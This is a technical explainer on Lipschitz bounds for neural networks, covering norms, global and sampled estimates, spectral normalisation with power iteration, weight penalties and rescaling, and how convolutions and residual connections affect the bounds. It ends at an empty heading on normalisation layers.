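# Lipschitz constraints on neural networks: spectral normalisation, gradient penalties, and the inputs their guarantees cover

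## What a Lipschitz bound says, and for which inputs

A Lipschitz bound limits how much a function's output can change for a given change in its input. If a function has a Lipschitz bound of 5, moving the input by some distance moves the output by at most five times that distance. The name comes from the German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz (1832–1903), who used the condition to determine when a differential equation has exactly one solution (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026, *Lipschitz Thinking*). Researchers now apply it to neural networks. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns one list of numbers (the pixels of an image, the readings of a sensor) into another, such as a score for each possible label.

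Ordinary training does not keep a network's output from changing a lot when its input changes slightly. Two methods try to limit this change. Spectral normalisation divides each layer's weights by an estimate of the most they can stretch a vector. A gradient penalty adds a term to the training loss that penalises slopes of the wrong size at sampled inputs. People tend to call the resulting networks "Lipschitz-constrained" in either case, but the limit may hold for every possible input, only inside some region, or only at the points somebody checked.

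### The constant and its norms

Write f for the network and x and y for two inputs. The Lipschitz constant of f is the smallest number L for which

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − y‖

whichever x and y one picks. The double bars stand for a norm, a way of measuring the length of a list of numbers, and the two sides of the inequality need not use the same one. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, attach both norms to the symbol for the constant, along with the set from which x and y may come. That is a good habit, because the number means little without them.

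A function's Lipschitz constant depends on the norm used to measure changes in its input. For a function that adds up the 784 pixel values of a 28-by-28 image, raising every pixel by 0.01 raises the sum by 7.84. Under the maximum norm, which records only the largest change in any one pixel, the input has changed by 0.01, so the ratio of output change to input change is 784. Under the Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of squares), the input has changed by 0.28, so the ratio is 28. Each ratio is the function's exact Lipschitz constant under that norm. The constant also depends on the units of the input. Rescaling the pixels from the range 0–1 to the range 0–255 divides every constant by 255, though the network's behaviour is unchanged.

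### Slopes, singular values and the product over layers

The Lipschitz constant of a smooth function with a single output is its steepest slope over all inputs. The gradient, the vector of the output's partial derivatives, points in the direction of steepest rise, and its Euclidean length is the slope in that direction. So if distances between inputs are Euclidean, the Lipschitz constant is the largest gradient length over all inputs. A function with several outputs has a Jacobian instead, a matrix with one row of partial derivatives per output. The Lipschitz constant is then the most that the Jacobian can stretch a vector, over all inputs. In Euclidean length, the most a matrix can stretch a vector is its largest singular value, also called its spectral norm.

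Many networks are not smooth because they use the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and so has a kink at zero. Jordan and Dimakis extended the result to these networks using Clarke's generalised Jacobian. Where a kink leaves the ordinary Jacobian undefined, the generalised Jacobian consists of the limits of nearby Jacobians and all weighted averages of those limits. Software can also return the wrong slope where a ReLU's input is zero. For example, the function 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere, but the neural network library PyTorch returns 2 at zero because it takes the ReLU's slope there to be 0. Jordan and Dimakis proved that this kind of error can arise only for a vanishingly small set of weight settings.

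A typical layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, adds a fixed vector and applies the ReLU to each entry. Adding the same vector to two points doesn't change the distance between them, and the ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so the layer's Lipschitz constant is at most the spectral norm of W. For other activation functions, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives constants of 1/4 for the sigmoid and 1/2 for the softmax, correcting earlier papers that gave 1 for both.

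If one layer stretches distances at most A times and the next at most B times, the two in sequence stretch them at most AB times. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) calculated a bound for each of the eight weight layers of AlexNet, an image classifier. The bounds range from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 793,000.

That product is a valid upper bound but usually far too high, because the direction one layer stretches most is seldom the direction the next layer stretches most. Suppose one matrix doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next does the reverse. Each has spectral norm 2, so the product is 4, but applying both matrices leaves every vector unchanged, so the true constant is 1. Computing the true constant is NP-hard for the Euclidean norm. For two other common norms, Jordan and Dimakis showed that, under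 a standard assumption of complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee even a rough approximation. For all but small networks, people therefore either compute an upper bound on the constant or measure a lower bound.

### Attackers and feedback loops

Much of the interest in such bounds comes from adversarial examples, inputs altered very slightly, on purpose, so that a classifier gets them wrong. Szegedy and colleagues, who named them, found alterations averaging 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, that raised a small handwritten-digit network's error rate on its training images from zero to 100%. Larger random noise, of 0.1 per pixel, caused no errors. They also noted that large bounds on the Lipschitz constant do not prove that adversarial examples exist, but "small bounds guarantee that no such examples can appear". For this to hold, the bound must be small relative to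 the margin, the gap between the winning class's score and the runner-up's. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 0.001 reduces its constant a thousandfold, but every adversarial example still works as well as before. The margin divided by the constant, up to a fixed factor, gives a certified radius, a distance within which no alteration can change the predicted class.

Control engineers need the bound for a different reason. A feedback controller measures the state of a machine, such as the tilt and speed of a drone, and issues a command that changes the state it will measure next, so any discrepancy goes round the loop repeatedly. If each trip multiplies the discrepancy by at most 0.9, at most about half a percent of it remains after fifty trips. If the limit is 1.1, the discrepancy could grow 117-fold. A map with a Lipschitz constant below 1 is called a contraction. The product rule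 applies to the loop as it does to a stack of layers, and if the controller is a neural network, its Lipschitz constant is one of the factors. To ensure that the product is below 1, an engineer needs an upper bound on that factor rather than an estimate that may be too low.

### Global, regional and sampled claims

A global bound is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant that holds for every pair of inputs, including static that no camera would record. A single pair with a larger ratio of output change to input change refutes it. A valid global bound protects against an attacker who can choose any input, and a control engineer can rely on it without first working out which states the machine might reach. However, a valid bound can be too large to be useful. For ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of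 Neural Networks*, found that the product of the layer bounds was about 40 orders of magnitude larger than the steepest slope they could measure. Some networks have no global bound, because the standard attention layer of language models has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs.

A regional bound is an upper bound proved only for inputs inside a stated region. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (2022) uses a typical region, a small ball around one given input, which here contains all inputs in which no entry differs from the original by more than a set amount. Shrinking the region never raises the constant. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (2021) proves this, along with a regional version of the product rule in which each layer's region must contain every output the previous layer can produce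 from its own region. Two inputs refute a regional bound only if both lie inside the region and their outputs are further apart than the bound allows. The bound protects as well as a global one against an attacker who cannot leave the region, such as one who can change each pixel by at most 0.1. For a controller, someone must also show that the machine stays inside the region.

A sampled estimate of the Lipschitz constant is the largest slope found at a finite set of inputs. One can compute the slope between pairs of inputs, or the norm of the Jacobian at each input. Khromov and Singh prefer the Jacobian because pairs took more work and gave worse estimates. A pair tests only one direction, while the Jacobian's norm accounts for the steepest direction at its input. Both methods give a lower bound on the true constant. They can't establish an upper bound, because the network may be steeper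 at an input outside the sample.

Exact Lipschitz constants can be computed for small networks, which shows how far off the estimates are. *Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity* (Nazarov, Gehret and colleagues, 2025) used a network with two hidden layers of 20 units that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. The network's exact constant was 349.7. The largest of 150,000 sampled slopes was 277.2, about 21% too low, and sampling more heavily where slopes looked steep still gave an estimate 17% too low. A proved upper bound was 479.5. Jordan and Dimakis had made a similar comparison on a network with one more hidden layer, over a region in which each pixel could move by 0.1. Random sampling was 42% too low there, while a bound built from the product of the layer norms was 213% too high.

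Khromov and Singh nevertheless argue that the sampled figure is the better guide to how a network behaves on the data it will meet. They trained a classifier on points in a square. The steepest slope was 135.8 at the training points and 144.2 across a million points spread densely over the square, while the product bound was 389.1. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they blended the 1,000 images with the steepest slopes to look for steeper ones, and the distribution of slopes shifted upwards by less than a factor of two. This is persuasive evidence about typical behaviour, but not about inputs an attacker chooses. A square is also much easier to search than a space of images. A million points can cover it, but a grid with only two values per pixel on a 28-by-28 image already has about 10^236 points. Steep regions can also be very small. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional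 Neural Networks* (2018) reports local constants that are large only in a small neighbourhood around each sample, with a maximum about a thousand times the constant measured empirically.

Whether such steep places matter depends on who chooses the input. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, compared the smallest alteration that changes a classifier's answer with the amount of noise needed in a random direction. If the boundary between classes is not too curved, the noise has to be larger by a factor of about √d, where d is the number of input entries, because in high dimensions a random direction is nearly at right angles to the shortest path to the boundary. For a 784-pixel digit the factor is 28, so the 0.058 per pixel of Szegedy and colleagues would correspond to random noise of roughly 1.6 per pixel, more than the whole range from black to white.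 Szegedy and colleagues' tests fit this reasonably well, since digits under noise of 1.0 per pixel, hardly readable to a person, were still classified correctly 51% of the time. So a network can have steep places that a sampled estimate misses and still cope well with random noise. An attacker looks for those places and can exploit them without full control of the input. By Fawzi and colleagues' formula, somebody who can choose freely within a random 1% of the dimensions needs an alteration only about ten times the minimum.

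### When a limit on slope limits the change between two points

Many regional claims start from a gradient bound, which limits the slope to at most L at every point of the region. The Lipschitz inequality follows from adding up the changes in output along the straight line from x to y. Each small step changes the output by at most L times the step's length, so the total change is at most L times the distance from x to y. This argument requires the whole segment between x and y to lie in the region. A convex region contains the segment between any two of its points, so the argument works for every pair. Balls in any of the usual norms are convex, and so are boxes.

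A U-shaped region is not convex, and a function on it can have a Lipschitz constant much larger than its maximum slope. Suppose the U has two upright arms, each 1 wide and 10 tall, standing 1 apart and joined at the bottom by a strip 1 high, which is included in the arms' height. Let the function be 0 on the strip, fall by 1 for each unit climbed in the left arm and rise by 1 for each unit climbed in the right arm. Its slope never exceeds 1 in the U. At the top inner corners, which are 1 apart, the function is −9 and +9, so its Lipschitz constant on the U is at least 18. The gradient limit only controls the change along a path that stays inside the region. The path between these corners that goes down one arm, across and up the other is 19 units long, so a change of 18 is within the limit.

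Nazarov and colleagues point out that Jordan and Dimakis stated their theorem, that the constant equals the largest norm of the generalised Jacobian, for any open region, although their proof relies on convexity. The U is a counterexample to the theorem as stated. The measurements quoted above are still valid because Jordan and Dimakis ran them on boxes, which are convex. The regions people care about are often not convex. "Within 0.1 of some training image" describes a set of separate balls, and a gradient limit on all of them does not bound the change from one ball to another. The safe positions of a robot that must drive around an obstacle can form a U.

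### What a claim has to state

A Lipschitz bound should be reported with five things: the constant, the norm and units for the input, the norm for the output, the region, and whether the constant was proved or measured. A complete claim might read: "We proved by exact computation that, for images with pixels between 0 and 1, if no pixel of this image changes by more than 0.1, the difference between the two class scores changes by at most 350 times the largest change in any pixel." A measured constant should also come with the number of inputs used and how they were chosen. If the proof relies on a bound on the gradient, the region must be convex, or distance must be measured along paths inside it.

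## Normalising the weights of each layer

The product of the layers' spectral norms is a global upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant. Holding every layer's spectral norm at 1 during training therefore holds this bound at 1, without checking any inputs. *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues, 2018) introduced spectral normalisation as a way to do this, in order to fix a problem in image generation.

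A generative adversarial network, or GAN, trains two networks against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator scores whether an image is real or generated. The generator improves by following the discriminator's gradient. If the real and generated images don't overlap, some discriminator can tell them apart perfectly. Its gradient is zero, so the generator stops learning. Miyato and colleagues therefore restricted the discriminator to functions with a limited Lipschitz constant.

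### Why work on the weights

Other researchers had already limited the discriminator's slope with penalties at sampled inputs. Miyato and colleagues objected that, except by somewhat heuristic means, such penalties cannot regularise the discriminator outside the supports of the data and generator distributions (roughly, the sets of inputs those distributions can produce). The generator's support also changes during training, so a penalty applied now may have little effect on the discriminator's slope at images the generator produces later. The spectral norm of a weight matrix doesn't depend on the input, so a limit on it applies at every input.

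An experiment from the year before gives them some support. In *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, Yoshida and Miyato (2017) tracked how sensitive an image classifier's loss was to small changes in its input. During training, this gradient shrank at the training images but grew at the test images, and the gap between training and test accuracy widened. Small gradients at the training images did not carry over even to new images of the same kind. This evidence is indirect because none of the training methods they compared penalised the gradient directly.

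### One training update, step by step

Take a dense layer, one that multiplies its input by a full weight matrix W. The algorithm stores W without any constraint, along with a vector u that has one entry for each of the layer's outputs and starts out random. At every training update it does the following:

1. It multiplies u by the transpose of W and scales the result to length 1, which gives a vector v.
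2. It multiplies v by W and scales the result to length 1. This is the new u, which it keeps for the next update.
3. It computes the estimate s = uᵀWv.
4. It runs the network with W/s in place of W.
5. It works out how the training objective depends on W, taking into account that s depends on W too, and updates W.

The first two steps are one round of power iteration. Each round multiplies the vector's component along each singular direction of W by the square of that direction's singular value. The component with the largest singular value grows relative to the others, so the vector turns towards that direction. This works only if the largest singular value is strictly larger than the next one and the starting vector is not exactly perpendicular to the leading direction. A random starting vector is practically never perpendicular to it. For an n-by-n matrix, a round takes on the order of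 n² operations, while computing the norm directly takes on the order of n³, according to *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020).

The fifth step needs some care, because changing one entry of W has two effects on W/s. It changes that entry, and it changes s, which rescales every entry. Take the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), whose spectral norm is 6.708. Raising the 4 to 4.1 raises the norm to 6.776, so the division now shrinks the whole matrix by another 1%. In general, the derivative of the spectral norm with respect to W is the matrix uvᵀ, where u and v are the leading singular vectors. Write V for the objective that training raises and G for its gradient with respect to the normalised matrix. Miyato and colleagues' gradient is then

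∂V/∂W = (1/s) · (G − λuvᵀ),

where λ is the sum of the products of corresponding entries of G and W/s. λ is positive when scaling up the normalised matrix would raise V. In that case the term λuvᵀ pushes against the direction that W already stretches most, which keeps the layer from becoming too sensitive in a single direction.

Multiplying W by a positive constant leaves W/s unchanged, so the gradient has no component along W. A plain gradient step is therefore at right angles to W and can only make W longer. As W grows, s usually grows too, and the factor 1/s in the gradient makes later steps smaller.

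### The bound and what it assumes

If every estimate were exact, each normalised matrix would have spectral norm 1. If every activation function also had a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, the product rule would give the network a global bound of 1 in Euclidean norms. The ReLU meets this condition, and so does the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small factor instead of replacing them with zero. Some newer activations don't, such as Swish, a smooth alternative to the ReLU whose slope reaches about 1.1. Ten layers of Swish would raise the bound from 1 to about 2.6. The argument also applies only to dense layers, because a convolution's stored weights are not the matrix that multiplies its input, and standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant to divide by.

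### What one round of power iteration misses

The estimate uᵀWv can be lower than the true spectral norm but never higher, because u and v have length 1 and the spectral norm is the most that W stretches any unit vector. Dividing W by the estimate therefore leaves a matrix whose norm is at least 1. As *Quantum Orthogonal Separable Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025) sets out, this norm is the true norm divided by the estimate, and any excess over 1 carries into the layer's Lipschitz bound.

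Dividing a weight matrix by an underestimate of its spectral norm leaves its norm above 1. For example, the matrix W with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) has singular values √45 ≈ 6.708 and √5 ≈ 2.236. Power iteration starting from v = (1, 0) first computes Wv = (3, 4), which has length 5, so u = (0.6, 0.8). It then computes Wᵀu = (5, 4), whose length, √41 ≈ 6.403, is the estimate after one full round. Dividing W by this estimate gives a matrix with norm 6.708/6.403 ≈ 1.048. Ten such layers have a product bound of about 1.59 instead of 1.

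That calculation multiplies by W first, as does the code in PyTorch's *Source code for torch.nn.utils.parametrizations*. Miyato and colleagues' algorithm stores u and multiplies by the transpose first. Starting it from u = (1, 0) happens to be much less lucky, because that vector is far from the leading direction on the output side:

| Start | Rounds | Estimate | Norm after division | Bound for ten such layers |
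|---|---|---|---|---|
| v = (1, 0) | 1 | 6.403 | 1.048 | 1.59 |
| v = (1, 0) | 2 | 6.704 | 1.0006 | 1.006 |
| u = (1, 0) | 1 | 5.000 | 1.342 | 18.9 |
| u = (1, 0) | 2 | 6.672 | 1.005 | 1.056 |

The second round helps so much because the two singular values are far apart. Each round multiplies the unwanted part of the vector, relative to the wanted part, by the square of the ratio of the singular values, which is 1/9 here. If the ratio were 0.99, halving the unwanted part would take about 35 rounds. With only two singular values, that delay would be nearly harmless, because even settling on the smaller one gives an estimate only 1% too low. In a large matrix, many more directions can contribute to the error. *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (2024) reports that the estimate can be loose even after 100 rounds, and offers a rescaling that bounds the norm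 from above instead.

PyTorch's *torch.nn.utils.parametrizations.spectral_norm* reduces the initial error by running 15 rounds when a user first applies it to a layer. It then runs one round, by default, each time the network uses the weights in training. The manual page includes an example with a new layer of 20 inputs and 40 outputs. The layer's norm after normalisation is 1.0081, so ten layers like it would have a bound of about 1.08.

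### Why a stored vector usually keeps the error small

The algorithm runs one round per update, starting from the u it stored last time. W has changed only slightly since then, so a thousand updates come close to a thousand rounds on a single matrix. One round from a new random vector would give a poor estimate. Reusing u works best late in training, when W changes least. People usually lower the learning rate towards the end, and the growth of W described above also makes each step smaller relative to W.

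Miyato and colleagues measured the spectral norms left after normalisation in a discriminator with seven convolutional layers. The algorithm reshapes each convolutional layer's weights into a matrix and normalises that, so these are the norms of the reshaped matrices. Most stayed within 0.05 of 1 throughout training. The sixth and seventh layers were off by more than 0.1 at first and then settled near 1. If all seven norms were 1.05, their product would be about 1.41.

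This record is good, but it doesn't prove that the next network will behave the same way. A small change in W can change its spectral norm only slightly but its leading direction completely. Suppose a layer's two largest singular values are 1.00 and 0.99, and the stored vector has converged to the direction of the first. A few updates then raise the second to 1.01. The stored vector's component along the new leading direction grows by only about 2% per round relative to the old one, so if it starts at a millionth of the old one's size, it needs about 700 rounds to match it. Until then the estimate stays near 1.00. The gradient's correction term also keeps acting against the old direction, so it does little to stop the new largest singular value from growing further.

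If the stored vector has no component in the new direction, it never turns towards it. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) describes this failure in batch normalisation, a layer that rescales each feature separately and so acts as a diagonal matrix. The stored vector converged to a vector with a single non-zero entry, then stayed the same however much the other parameters changed. Adding a small perturbation to the vector in every round avoided the problem.

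PyTorch's version has one more source of error, because it updates the vectors only in training mode. The last training step changes W, and PyTorch does not update the vectors again afterwards. The finished network therefore divides W by an estimate computed from the final W and slightly outdated vectors.

In some uses, even a small excess over the limit matters a great deal. An invertible residual network adds a learned function to each layer's input and requires that function to be a contraction, which guarantees that one can recover the input from the output. *Invertible Residual Networks* (2018) therefore aims for a spectral norm of c, with c below 1, but acknowledges that the underestimate means this limit "is not guaranteed". A later survey, *Structure preserving deep learning* (2020), notes that the constraint nonetheless held in practice. Choosing c = 0.9 leaves a margin for error,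 because the normalised matrix has a norm below 1 as long as the original matrix's true norm is less than 1.11 times the estimate. With this choice, the 2-by-2 matrix above would have a norm of 0.94 after one round from v = (1, 0), but a norm of 1.21, which is too high, after one round from u = (1, 0).

These errors affect the size of the bound, but the bound still covers every input. The training procedure alone does not guarantee that the norms of the final dense matrices have a product of 1, but an engineer can compute those norms directly after training.

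### Penalising, dividing or rescaling

Spectral normalisation developed from a penalty that Yoshida and Miyato had added to the training loss, equal to λ/2 times the sum of the squared spectral norms of all the weight matrices. The penalty's gradient for one matrix is λσuvᵀ, where σ is the spectral norm and u and v are the corresponding left and right singular vectors. They estimated σ, u and v with one round of power iteration from a stored vector.

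The penalty's main advantage is that it acts only on the largest singular value. Ordinary weight decay penalises the sum of the squared singular values, so it shrinks the matrix in every direction and can lose information about the input. For the matrix with singular values 6.708 and 2.236, a weight-decay step that shrinks the first by 10% also shrinks the second by 10%, while a spectral-penalty step of the same strength shrinks only the first. In Yoshida and Miyato's experiments, the spectral penalty gave the best test accuracy in all four settings with large training batches. In one of them, a DenseNet classifier for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, it reached 69.7%, against 67.1% with weight decay and 63.9% with neither. With small batches, the same network did slightly better with weight decay, reaching 71.8% against 70.9% with the spectral penalty.

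With a penalty, the norm settles at a value that balances the penalty against the fit to the training data, and that value isn't known until training ends. Yoshida and Miyato wrote that their penalty "reduces the gradient at any point", which is a little too strong. It reduces an upper bound on the gradient's size that holds at every point, but the gradient at a particular input can still grow while the bound falls.

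Dividing by the spectral norm, by contrast, fixes the norm in advance, apart from estimation error. Miyato and colleagues got good results with it without tuning. It also leaves the ratios between singular values free. They compared it with weight normalisation, which scales each row of the matrix to length 1 and so fixes the sum of the squared singular values. A matrix normalised that way can stretch one direction as much as possible only if all its other singular values are zero, and the discriminators they trained with weight normalisation tended to rely on a few features. Division adds little computation after training because one can compute the constrained weights once and store them, as Brau and colleagues point out for this kind of method.

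The drawback of always dividing is that it fixes the largest singular value at 1 whether or not that suits the layer. A matrix with norm 0.2 gets scaled up by a factor of five. Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2021), in *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity*, instead rescale a matrix only when its norm exceeds a chosen limit k. After each ordinary training step they replace W with

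W / max(1, ‖W‖/k).

A weight matrix whose norm is at most k stays as it is, and one with a larger norm shrinks until its norm is k. If the network has d layers and each activation has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, the network's Lipschitz constant is at most k^d. The choice of k matters a lot, since k = 2 over ten layers gives a bound of 1,024.

Gouk and colleagues had tried penalising the product of the layers' norms, which is the bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, but found deep networks difficult to train that way. They also considered penalising the sum. For linear models, a penalty and a hard limit are equivalent, but the proof requires a convex training objective and an algorithm that reaches a critical point, and deep learning usually has neither. Their method also works in other norms. If inputs and outputs are measured by the sum of absolute values, the most a matrix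 can stretch a vector is its largest column sum of absolute values. In the maximum norm, it is the largest row sum of absolute values. For the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), these are 7 and 9. Both can be computed exactly, without power iteration, which can underestimate the norm.

In Gouk and colleagues' experiments, the limit worked better than the penalty. On CIFAR-100, a VGG19 network reached 68.3% accuracy with a limit on the spectral norm, 65.3% with the spectral penalty and 65.5% with neither. Adding dropout, which switches off random units during training, raised accuracy to 71.8% with the limit and 67.0% with the penalty. The comparison isn't entirely like for like, because the limit used an estimate of the full convolution's norm, while the penalty used the reshaped weights. An epoch of training took 52 seconds with the spectral limit, 48 with the penalty, 42 with limits based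 on row or column sums, and 40 with none of these.

When rescaling acts, it still shrinks every singular value, including those already within the limit. Reducing the example matrix's norm to 3 takes its singular values from 6.708 and 2.236 to 3 and 1. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, proposed capping the singular values at the limit instead, which would leave 3 and 2.236. An exact cap requires computing all the singular values, so they approximate it by applying polynomials to the matrix. In a comparison of constraint methods over 2,400 training runs, capping and spectral normalisation gave the best accuracy for a given Lipschitz bound.

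They also found that the choice of optimiser matters. The widely used AdamW doesn't control the spectral norm of its updates. Muon, a newer optimiser, keeps that norm at or below the learning rate η, as long as its internal approximation doesn't overshoot. Weight decay of strength λ multiplies W by 1 − λη at each step. When Muon is combined with weight decay, if the norm of W is at most 1/λ before a step, it is at most (1 − λη)/λ + η = 1/λ afterwards. A network that starts within the limit therefore stays within it, and the proof doesn't depend on estimating any singular vector. With Muon and capping, they trained a small image classifier to 45% accuracy with a Lipschitz bound of 15.2. A network with the same accuracy, trained with AdamW and weight decay, had a bound of 7,618.8.

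The penalty is a reasonable choice for someone who only wants better test accuracy, though a limit on the norms seems to work at least as well. Someone who needs to state a bound in advance is better off dividing or rescaling the weights, then checking the final norms.

### What the method did for GANs, and why

Spectral normalisation became popular in 2018 because of its results on images. Miyato and colleagues measured these with the inception score, an automatic measure of the quality and variety of generated images. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, real images score 11.24. With the same standard discriminator, spectral normalisation scored 7.42, a gradient penalty 6.68 and clipping each weight to a fixed range 6.41. Pushing all the singular values towards 1 did about as well as spectral normalisation, at 7.40, and did better on a second collection, STL-10. Spectral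 normalisation also worked at high learning rates that made training with the gradient penalty fail. Adding spectral normalisation to the gradient penalty raised the penalty's score from 6.68 to 7.20, but that version multiplied each normalised matrix by a learned factor, so the bound of 1 no longer held.

Lin, Sekar and Fanti (2020), in *Why Spectral Normalization Stabilizes GANs*, explained spectral normalisation's success in GANs by its effect on the gradient with respect to the weights. Training becomes unstable when this gradient explodes and stalls when it vanishes. They proved that in a normalised ReLU network with L layers and no biases, the gradient's length is at most √L times the length of the input. A Lipschitz bound alone doesn't imply this, because it limits the gradient with respect to the input. Other ways of limiting spectral norms also prevent explosion, as Lin (2022) acknowledges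 in *Why spectral normalization stabilizes GANs*, so this can't be the whole reason that spectral normalisation did better than they did.

Lin and colleagues emphasise vanishing gradients more. Gradients can vanish when weights are too small, because signals fade from layer to layer, or too large, because activations reach ranges where the activation function is nearly flat. LeCun initialisation, a standard remedy from the 1990s, draws each starting weight with a variance of one over the number of inputs to the unit. Lin and colleagues proved that dividing a random m-by-n matrix by its spectral norm gives entries with a variance of at most 1/max(m, n), which equals the LeCun variance when a layer has as many inputs as outputs. The proof covers random weights, as at the start of training, but in their experiments the variances stayed close to this value throughout training.

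Lin and colleagues compared two versions of spectral normalisation for convolutions. Miyato and colleagues had divided by the norm of the reshaped weights, which can be smaller than the layer's true norm but never larger. Dividing by the true norm properly enforces a Lipschitz bound of 1, but with this version the gradients vanished and the images got worse. Multiplying every normalised layer by 1.75 brought the quality back to about the level of the original. Over eight layers, that factor raises the bound from 1 to about 88, so the discriminator did not need a bound of 1 to train well. Lin and colleagues add that their account may be incomplete, and that updates at right angles to the weights could also speed up training.

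Work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, separates the two effects more directly. *Spectral Normalisation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that normalising some layers of game-playing agents strongly improved their performance, and attributes this to changed optimisation rather than to a smoother function. *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* (2023) describes a test of this explanation that left every layer unnormalised and changed only the optimiser, to imitate the effect of normalisation on the updates. This change recovered the improvement and sometimes exceeded it.

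## Layers for which the simple recipe fails

Dividing each weight matrix by its spectral norm gives a global Lipschitz bound of 1 for a plain stack of dense layers and ReLUs, but few modern networks are built this way. Image classifiers use convolutions, shortcuts that skip layers, and batch normalisation, while language models use shortcuts, layer normalisation and attention. Shortcuts and normalisation layers contribute factors to the bound that the recipe does not account for, and convolutions and attention need separate calculations.

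### Convolutions

A convolutional layer computes each output pixel as a weighted sum of a small patch of input pixels, using the same weights, called the kernel, at every position. The operation is linear, so a matrix represents it, but that matrix is very large. For a 32-by-32 image with one channel (one number per pixel), it is 1,024 by 1,024. The reshaped matrix that Miyato and colleagues normalised has only one row per output channel and one column for each weight feeding that channel. Its norm limits how much the layer can stretch a single patch, but patches overlap, so each pixel affects several outputs.

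A 3-by-3 kernel with one channel and every weight equal to 1/3 reshapes into a single row of nine entries. The norm of that row is √(9 × 1/9) = 1, so spectral normalisation leaves the kernel unchanged. If every pixel of the input image is 1 and the layer uses circular padding, which treats opposite edges of the image as neighbours, every output pixel is 9 × 1/3 = 3, so the layer triples the image's length. The layer's true norm is exactly 3, because it can't exceed the sum of the absolute weights, which is also 3. *Spectrum Extraction and Clipping for Implicitly Linear Layers* (2024) shows that the exact norm is similarly easy to compute whenever all the weights are positive and the layer has a single input or output channel. A ReLU doesn't change positive numbers, so ten of these layers with ReLUs between them multiply the image by 3^10. The network's Lipschitz constant is therefore 59,049,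 although the product of the reshaped norms is 1.

For a 3-by-3 kernel, the true norm is at most 3 times the reshaped one. Each pixel lies in at most nine patches, so the patches' squared lengths add up to at most nine times the image's, and taking square roots gives the factor of 3. The exact factor depends on the kernel, and is 1 when only one weight is non-zero. Miyato and colleagues are therefore not quite right to say in a footnote that stride and padding change the answer only by "some predefined K". Dividing the kernel by three times the reshaped norm would give a valid bound, but it would shrink many kernels more than necessary.

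Sedghi, Gupta and Long (2018), in *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers*, showed how to compute the norm exactly. A circular convolution with one channel multiplies each wave pattern by a number, and the magnitudes of these numbers are the layer's singular values. The numbers are given by the kernel's Fourier transform, which measures how much of each wave pattern the kernel contains. The kernel of thirds multiplies a constant image by 3 and a chequerboard by 1/3. With m input and m output channels, each frequency has an m-by-m matrix, and the layer's singular values are all the singular values of these matrices. For a 32-by-32 image, this takes roughly a million times less computation than decomposing the full matrix, and the code is two lines long.

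Many practical layers pad the image with zeros instead of wrapping it around. The circular calculation still gives a valid upper bound when run for a slightly larger image, because an image with a border of zeros is one possible input to the circular convolution, and cropping the output cannot increase its norm. With zero padding, the kernel of thirds has a norm of 2.98 on a 32-by-32 image and 2.28 on a 4-by-4 image. Stride reduces the norm more. A layer with stride 2 computes outputs only at every second position in each direction, so its patches overlap less, and the norm falls to 1.67. With stride 3 the patches don't overlap at all, and the reshaped norm of 1 is correct.

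Sedghi and colleagues also used their exact method to cap the singular values during training. Capping can spread a kernel over the whole image, so they then zeroed every weight outside the original window, which can push the norm back above the cap. Doing this every 100 steps cut the test error of a 32-layer classifier on CIFAR-10 from 6.2% to 5.3%. Capping the reshaped matrix gave the same best accuracy so, as with GANs, the reshaped norm is good enough if the only goal is better results. It was slower, however, when they capped at every step, taking 14,490 seconds for 10,000 training batches, compared with 11,004 for the exact method.

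### Residual connections

A residual block computes x + g(x), where x is its input and g is a branch of ordinary layers. The Lipschitz constant of a sum is at most the sum of the constants, as Luo and colleagues prove, so a branch with constant 1 gives a block with a bound of 2. Ten such blocks in sequence have a bound of 2^10 = 1,024. The true constant reaches 1,024 if every branch returns its input, because every block then doubles its input. If every branch returns −x instead, the output is always zero and the true constant is 0. The weights have the same norms in both cases, so a bound calculated from those norms must cover the larger constant.

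One remedy is for the residual block to average its input and its branch's output instead of adding them. The block computes (1 − α)x + αg(x) for some α between 0 and 1. If the branch g has a Lipschitz bound of 1, so does the block, and so does any stack of such blocks. Newhouse and colleagues use this form and set α to one over the number of residual connections.

Another option is to keep the full input and scale down only the branch, giving x + αg(x). *LipsFormer* (2023) does this in a modified transformer (the attention-based type of network behind language models) for images. If every branch has a Lipschitz constant of at most κ and α is one over the number of blocks, the bound for all the blocks together is at most e^κ at any depth. For ten blocks with κ = 1, it is 1.1^10, or about 2.6.

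Both remedies work only if the branches' own Lipschitz constants are small. With κ = 8 and ten blocks, averaging gives a bound of 202 and scaling gives 357. Some later designs choose the branch so that it partly cancels the input, which gives the whole block a bound of 1 without scaling the branch down by depth.

### Batch and layer normalisation

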